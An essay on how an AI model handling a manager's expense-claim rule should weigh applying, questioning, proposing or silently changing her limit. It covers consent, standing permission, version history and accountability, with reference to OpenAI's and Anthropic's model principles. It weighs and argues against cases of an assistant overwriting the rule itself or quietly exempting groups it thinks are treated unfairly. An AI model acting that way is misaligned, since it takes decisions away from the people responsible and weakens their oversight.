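A researcher can test the manager's control over her rule only after something has changed it. Much of that control depends on what an assistant does earlier, when it has a rule to apply and evidence for a better one.

### Four policies for one expense rule

The assistant could apply the rule as written and say nothing about the errors just below 500. It could apply the rule and tell the manager that claims between 430 and 500 often contain errors. It could propose a limit of 430 and wait for her answer. Or it could change the limit and report what it had done.

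In the invented office with 1,000 claims a year, her rule makes 60 mistakes and a limit of 430 would make 45. Suppose the assistant has its evidence on 1 January, and the manager takes a month to read any message but then agrees to the new limit:

| | Mistakes in the year | Messages to read | Whose limit applies in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply as written | 60 | 0 | Hers |
| Apply and raise the doubt | 60, or fewer if she edits the rule | 1 | Hers |
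| Propose and wait | About 46 | 1 | Hers |
| Change and report | 45 | 1 | The assistant's |

Asking first leads to about one extra mistake over the year. If she would have refused the new limit, changing it before asking her sends about four extra claims to review in January, and probably one of those claims is sound.

The number of extra mistakes caused by waiting is the number the change would prevent each month, multiplied by the months she takes to answer. That number is small here, but if the rule were about drug doses, the mistakes could injure people. Even then, the better remedy is usually to get a quicker answer, for instance from a pharmacist who can decide within minutes.

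The assistant should apply the rule without comment if she has asked for no comments or if the only evidence for changing it is three odd claims. Otherwise, if the assistant says nothing, she can still change her rule but doesn't know that she has a reason to.

Raising a doubt can also go wrong. If the assistant sent a separate warning about every claim between 430 and 500, she would have to read 45 more claims, just as she would under the lower limit. One message about the pattern leaves the choice to her. She also has to work out the remedy herself, which takes longer than accepting a proposal but may produce a better rule, since she might know that most of those claims are for the same conference.

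*Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025), a review of 134 papers, separates agency (who intentionally initiates an action) from control (the operational means of carrying it out). An assistant that proposes a limit takes the initiative without taking control. For most changes to an expense rule, proposing and waiting seems the best default, because it gives her the assistant's evidence and requires only one message and a short delay.

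### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) describes how the company's models should treat the wording of an instruction and the intent behind it. In one of its examples, a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. The Model Spec says that, to avoid such accidents, the assistant should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's goals, and ask questions where appropriate. Lowering the manager's limit depends on the assumption that she wants as few audited mistakes as possible.

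In September 2025, OpenAI added principles to its Model Spec for assistants that take actions in the world. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the assistant should act only within a scope it has explicitly or implicitly agreed with the user, much as a consultant works under a contract. It should also prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. OpenAI's summary of the latest revision, from August 2026, mentions no change to these principles.

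The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally and to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. Claude should say when a course of action seems mistaken but respect the final decision of the person it is working for. It should also respect people's right to decide matters within their own purview.

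Both companies' principles favour an assistant that speaks up rather than silently obeying and asks before editing, but they leave much of the manager's case unresolved. If she uploads a year of claims and writes "see what you can do with my rule", she may have implicitly agreed to an edit, or only to an analysis. How far her purview extends is also unclear, because the rule determines how long other people wait for their money.

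The Model Spec also allows a model to disregard an instruction that it suspects is mistaken. That makes sense if she typed 5,000 in a rule after writing 500 in every email. But 500 was her judgement, and an assistant that treated it as a mistake because 430 performs better could disregard any rule it knew how to improve.

A later instruction overrides an earlier one from the same person, but its scope can be unclear. Suppose a claim for 510 goes to review and she types "oh, just pay him". She has overruled her rule for that claim. She may or may not have changed it for the next claim of 510, so the assistant would have to ask.

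Publishing principles doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them, either. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a way to check whether models follow their developers' specifications. It turned those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 test prompts for 16 models and used language models as judges. It also reports signs of faulty wording in some of the specifications' statements. An office that wants the manager's consent before any change would do better to build the software so that only her account can alter the live rule.

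### Who should write the first draft

The manager writes the first draft of the remedy when the assistant raises a doubt, but the assistant writes it when it proposes a limit. The main argument for having her draft first is that her version records what she wanted before she saw anyone else's number. This gives the assistant better evidence and makes her less likely to settle near 430 just because she read that number first.

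An AI draft can save time. It also helps people who can judge a rule more easily than they can write one, like the participants who knew a chatbot's reply was bad before they could say why. Even a poor draft may show them what they object to.

Evidence from writing suggests that the best order depends on which part of the work a person regards as theirs. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell et al., 2025) reports interviews with 15 writers who had used ChatGPT. People who wrote to convey information, such as academics, wanted to own the ideas and were happy for an AI to phrase them. Two described giving ChatGPT a list of their own points to turn into prose. Fiction writers cared more about their sentences. One hobbyist let an AI invent a setting so that they could get on with the writing, while a novelist considered ideas more or less common property and would not give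 up control of a single sentence.

A decision rule resembles the academics' writing, since few people are attached to the phrasing of an expense limit. That favours letting the manager draft the criteria and leaving the numbers to the assistant. The students who wrote rules for Chen and colleagues wanted much the same division, with suggested thresholds near their own first guesses. She might write:

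> Review large claims. Also review claims with no receipt, unless they are small.

The assistant could then show what "large" would mean at several different limits, so that no single number becomes the starting point.

Experiments have only indirectly compared having the person draft first with having the assistant draft first. In the study of personal goals, neither the person nor the model revised the other's draft. In the study of negotiators preparing for talks over food aid, the AI wrote most of the analysis, even for people who helped build it up. A direct test would give managers the same claims, have half of them draft a rule for the assistant to revise and the other half revise the assistant's draft, and then compare how well each group predicts and defends the results.

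### Suggestions and overwriting

The writers Reza and colleagues interviewed consistently said that being able to accept, reject or modify suggestions was essential to their sense of agency. They felt that an AI encroached on their ownership when it directly inserted or overwrote text. The novelist said that suggestions in a pop-up window would not change how they felt about the text, but said of direct insertion, "I think I would probably feel like I was losing some ownership".

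That remark is a prediction, and the researchers didn't test it by giving the writers two versions of a tool to compare. The study of negotiators did let people apply or reject an AI's changes, and this didn't detectably increase their sense of ownership. The two results may be compatible, because the novelist was imagining suggestions on their own prose, while the negotiators were approving changes to an analysis that was largely the AI's.

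A suggestion gives the manager more control than an overwrite, regardless of anyone's feelings about it. If she goes on holiday and reads nothing, a suggestion leaves her limit at 500, while an overwrite changes it to 430. An undo button doesn't remove this difference, because she has to notice the change before she can undo it.

Designers still often choose the more intrusive method. Reza and colleagues also classified 62 writing systems from the research literature. The most common approach, used in 23 of them, made the AI an active co-writer that put its text straight into the user's document. Half of the creative writing systems took this approach, although creative writing was where the interviewed writers cared most about controlling the sentences.

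Literary writers break grammatical rules on purpose, so the novelist also wanted to turn off particular corrections without losing the rest. The manager may likewise have a reason for a limit that looks wrong in the audit. If she has refused 430 because her staff would resent it, the assistant should record the refusal and raise the matter again only when it has new evidence. Otherwise it may wear her down until she agrees.

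### Which changes need consent

Asking about every comma would be absurd, so the assistant needs some way to tell which changes require her agreement. The kind of change is a reasonable guide:

| Change | Example | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Correction that alters no decision | "Reciept" becomes "receipt" | She agrees once to all such corrections and can see each one |
| Threshold | 500 becomes 430 | She agrees each time, or sets a range in advance |
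| Criterion added or dropped | First-time suppliers | She agrees each time, separately from other changes |
| Purpose | Cutting costs instead of catching errors | She or her employer decides before the assistant drafts a rule |

An assistant should check that a correction changes no decisions before calling it harmless. If ordinary code applies the rule, a spelling mistake in the rule's description doesn't affect any claim. But if a language model reads the description, even an equivalent wording can produce different verdicts, so the assistant should run old claims through both versions.

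Counting changed decisions would rank the other changes in the wrong order. In the invented office, lowering the limit to 430 changes 45 decisions and dropping the question about receipts changes only 35, but the question about receipts is the part of the rule that she has reasons for. If it disappeared, she would have to explain to the auditors why nobody asks for receipts any more. A new criterion needs separate consent for the same reason, since a colleague may ask her what is wrong with new suppliers.

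Changing a rule's purpose can have a greater effect than any edit to its text, because the purpose determines what counts as an improvement. The limit of 430 prevents 30 faulty payments and stops 15 sound claims. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the gain is 15. If stopping a sound claim is three times as bad as paying a faulty one, the result is 30 − 45 = −15, and the assistant should not have proposed the limit. Someone could change that weighting in a settings menu without changing the rule's text, and every later proposal would follow the new purpose.

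### Standing permission

The manager can avoid some requests by giving permission in advance:

> You may set the limit for large claims anywhere from 480 to 520 if an audit supports the change. Tell me the same day. This permission ends on 30 June.

The range is measured from the number she wrote, because permission to move the limit by 20 from its current value would let small changes add up indefinitely. The permission has an end date so that she reconsiders it instead of forgetting it.

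Without standing permission, the assistant may ask so often that she stops reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. Suppose it sends four requests a week, about 200 a year, and only ten of those add or drop a criterion. By the time one of the ten arrives, she may be clicking "accept" out of habit. Such a click can mean very little. One writer in the study by Reza and colleagues was glad to let Gmail finish emails but saw "an irony in pressing Tab to write 'Yours sincerely'".

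Bhatt and Mayer (2026), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction*, propose that systems explain each decision as they make it and let users accept, reject or modify suggestions at any time. They concede that this works poorly for frequent, minor interactions, where people prefer speed. The assistant could collect minor changes into a monthly list, but users could easily miss an important change in a list with an "accept all" button. The assistant should therefore propose new criteria separately.

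Too much standing permission causes the opposite problem. If she authorised "any change that improves accuracy", she would have few requests to read, but by the summer she would have very little idea what her rule was.

### Preferences that the system stores by itself

Some systems also store instructions that nobody typed. *GhostWriter* (Yeh, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental editor that analyses a person's writing style, by default after every 100 new characters, and uses the result to generate text. The user can read a summary of the style, edit the full description, and press a lock to stop automatic updates. These controls make the stored description a kind of editable explanation. But a page of 2,000 characters could trigger 20 updates, and someone who sees only the latest summary would have trouble saying what had changed.

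In an expenses system, stored preferences could change decisions while the written rule stayed the same. Suppose the manager pays a hotel bill of 520 without a review because the town had only one hotel. A system that saved "lenient about hotels" might pass the next bill of 520 from a city with hundreds of hotels. Bhatt and Mayer describe a scenario in which a warehouse robot stops at one metre instead of a metre and a half after its operator overrides it, and the system logs the override as a preference. They leave open how a system should balance what it has learned against conflicting new signals.

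It is safer for the manager if the assistant treats a stored preference as a proposed criterion until she approves it. The Model Spec gives an assistant's own messages no authority as instructions. By that principle, if the assistant writes a note about hotels and reads it a month later, it should still treat the note as its own guess. This works only if the system labels the source of each note.

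The assistant should record the rule itself outside the conversation. OpenAI warns that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software drops part of it, favouring the newest and most relevant material, possibly without the user knowing. A limit that the manager set in January and never saved elsewhere could be missing from what the model reads in March.

### Keeping a record and going back

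A version history should let the manager, or someone who takes over her job, find out how the rule reached its present form. An entry might read:

> On 3 February, the manager accepted the assistant's proposal to lower the limit for large claims from 500 to 430. Applied to last year's claims, the new limit adds 45 reviews, of which 30 find errors and 15 do not. The manager's reason was, "We keep missing duplicate hotel bills." The manager refused a question about first-time suppliers the same day.

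The record should give the reason for a decision in the words of the person who made it, written when she decides, because a reason she gives later may be one she thought of afterwards. It should also include any proposal she refuses, because otherwise her successor may receive the same proposal and never learn that she objected.

The software should produce the entry by comparing the complete rule and settings before and after the change, because a list of intended changes can miss accidental ones. For example, on 10 January 2026 OpenAI lowered two settings for how long its GPT-5.2 model thinks before answering. The update also unintentionally lowered a third setting, Extended, which OpenAI restored on 4 February.

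Restoring a setting is easier when no later changes build on it. If the manager accepted 430 in February and a new question about hotels in April, undoing the February change would create a combination she has never used or tested. As with any other edit, she needs to see its effects before it goes live. The assistant must also restore any stored preferences, or the old wording may no longer produce the same decisions.

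Reversing a change can't undo the fortnight that one of her colleagues spent waiting for a refund. The history can at least identify the claims that the abandoned limit stopped, so that she can release those still in the queue and apologise for the rest.

### A user who would rather defer

An office manager in their first week might reasonably tell the assistant to choose the limit, because they know nothing about the office's claims and the assistant has a thousand of them to draw on. The writers whom Reza and colleagues interviewed also handed over more when they were short of time, doubted their own skill, trusted the AI or considered the task unimportant. Requiring every user to form a view on every number would go against the wishes of those who prefer to delegate.

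But a person who knows little will also struggle to notice a bad limit, and may never learn to if the assistant makes every decision. As a compromise, the assistant can ask only questions that a newcomer can answer. A newcomer may have no opinion about a limit of 430 but know whether they would rather pay a few faulty claims or make honest colleagues wait. The assistant can derive a provisional limit from that answer and set a date to review it, after the newcomer has seen some claims. The newcomer could also defer to an experienced colleague, who has the advantage of being accountable if the limit turns out badly.

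### A rule that harms other people

The manager can consent for herself, but not for the 15 people a year whose sound claims the lower limit would delay, and nobody asked them. This objection is stronger if the delays fall mostly on cleaners, who can least afford to wait for the company to repay them 450.

An assistant probably should not soften such a rule by itself. The manager may know that the cleaners have a company card and never claim expenses, and an assistant that quietly overrides rules it finds unfair imposes its own idea of fairness on everyone. Under the Model Spec, a model should obey developers and users except in specified categories of harm, and the highest-ranking rules require it to avoid breaking the law. An assistant following it should therefore refuse a hiring rule that unlawfully excludes women, but a harsh, legal expense limit is probably within the manager's discretion.

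The manager should still have to see the harm a rule would cause before she chooses it. The assistant can report which groups would wait longer and suggest a rule that spares them at a similar cost. If the assistant will not apply a rule, it should say so. A secret exception for cleaners might do some good, but it would leave the manager defending a rule the office doesn't follow.

### A rule that belongs to an organisation

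Sometimes the manager has no authority to change the rule. A company may want the same limit in every office, and it has good reason to stop people from relaxing the checks on their own expenses. The Model Spec supports this arrangement because it ranks a developer's instructions above a user's. If head office has fixed the limit at 500 in the software, the assistant should keep applying it even if the manager asks for a different one.

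OpenAI justifies giving developers broad latitude partly on the grounds that those who impose overly restrictive rules will be less competitive in an open market. That argument is weak inside a company, where the manager can't switch to a rival product for her expense claims. She may also be unable to see the developer's instructions, so she could mistake the assistant's refusal to change the limit for a fault.

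The assistant can respect head office's authority and still help her. It can tell her that she can't change the limit herself, unless it has been instructed to keep that confidential, and it can help her send head office the evidence for 430. This also helps head office, which sees totals rather than the individual claims she sees.

### Who answers for an adjusted rule

An assistant can give a reason for the limit of 430, but it cannot repay a colleague, lose its job or make an apology that involves any sacrifice. Someone else has to answer for the rule, most obviously the manager who accepted the change. Her colleagues need one person to complain to, and she is more likely to read proposals if she has to defend them.

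But it would be unfair to hold only her responsible. If the software showed her a misleading explanation, or sent her 200 requests a year when she had ten minutes a week to read them, her name in the history makes it easy for other people to shift the blame to her. The supplier should answer for whether the evidence was accurate and whether the software did what the record shows. Her employer should answer for the purpose of the rule and for giving her the time and authority to refuse a change.

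Standing permission divides responsibility in the same way. If she allowed the software to set the limit anywhere between 480 and 520, she is responsible for a limit of 485, even if she was on holiday when it took effect. If the software moved it to 430, the supplier must explain why.
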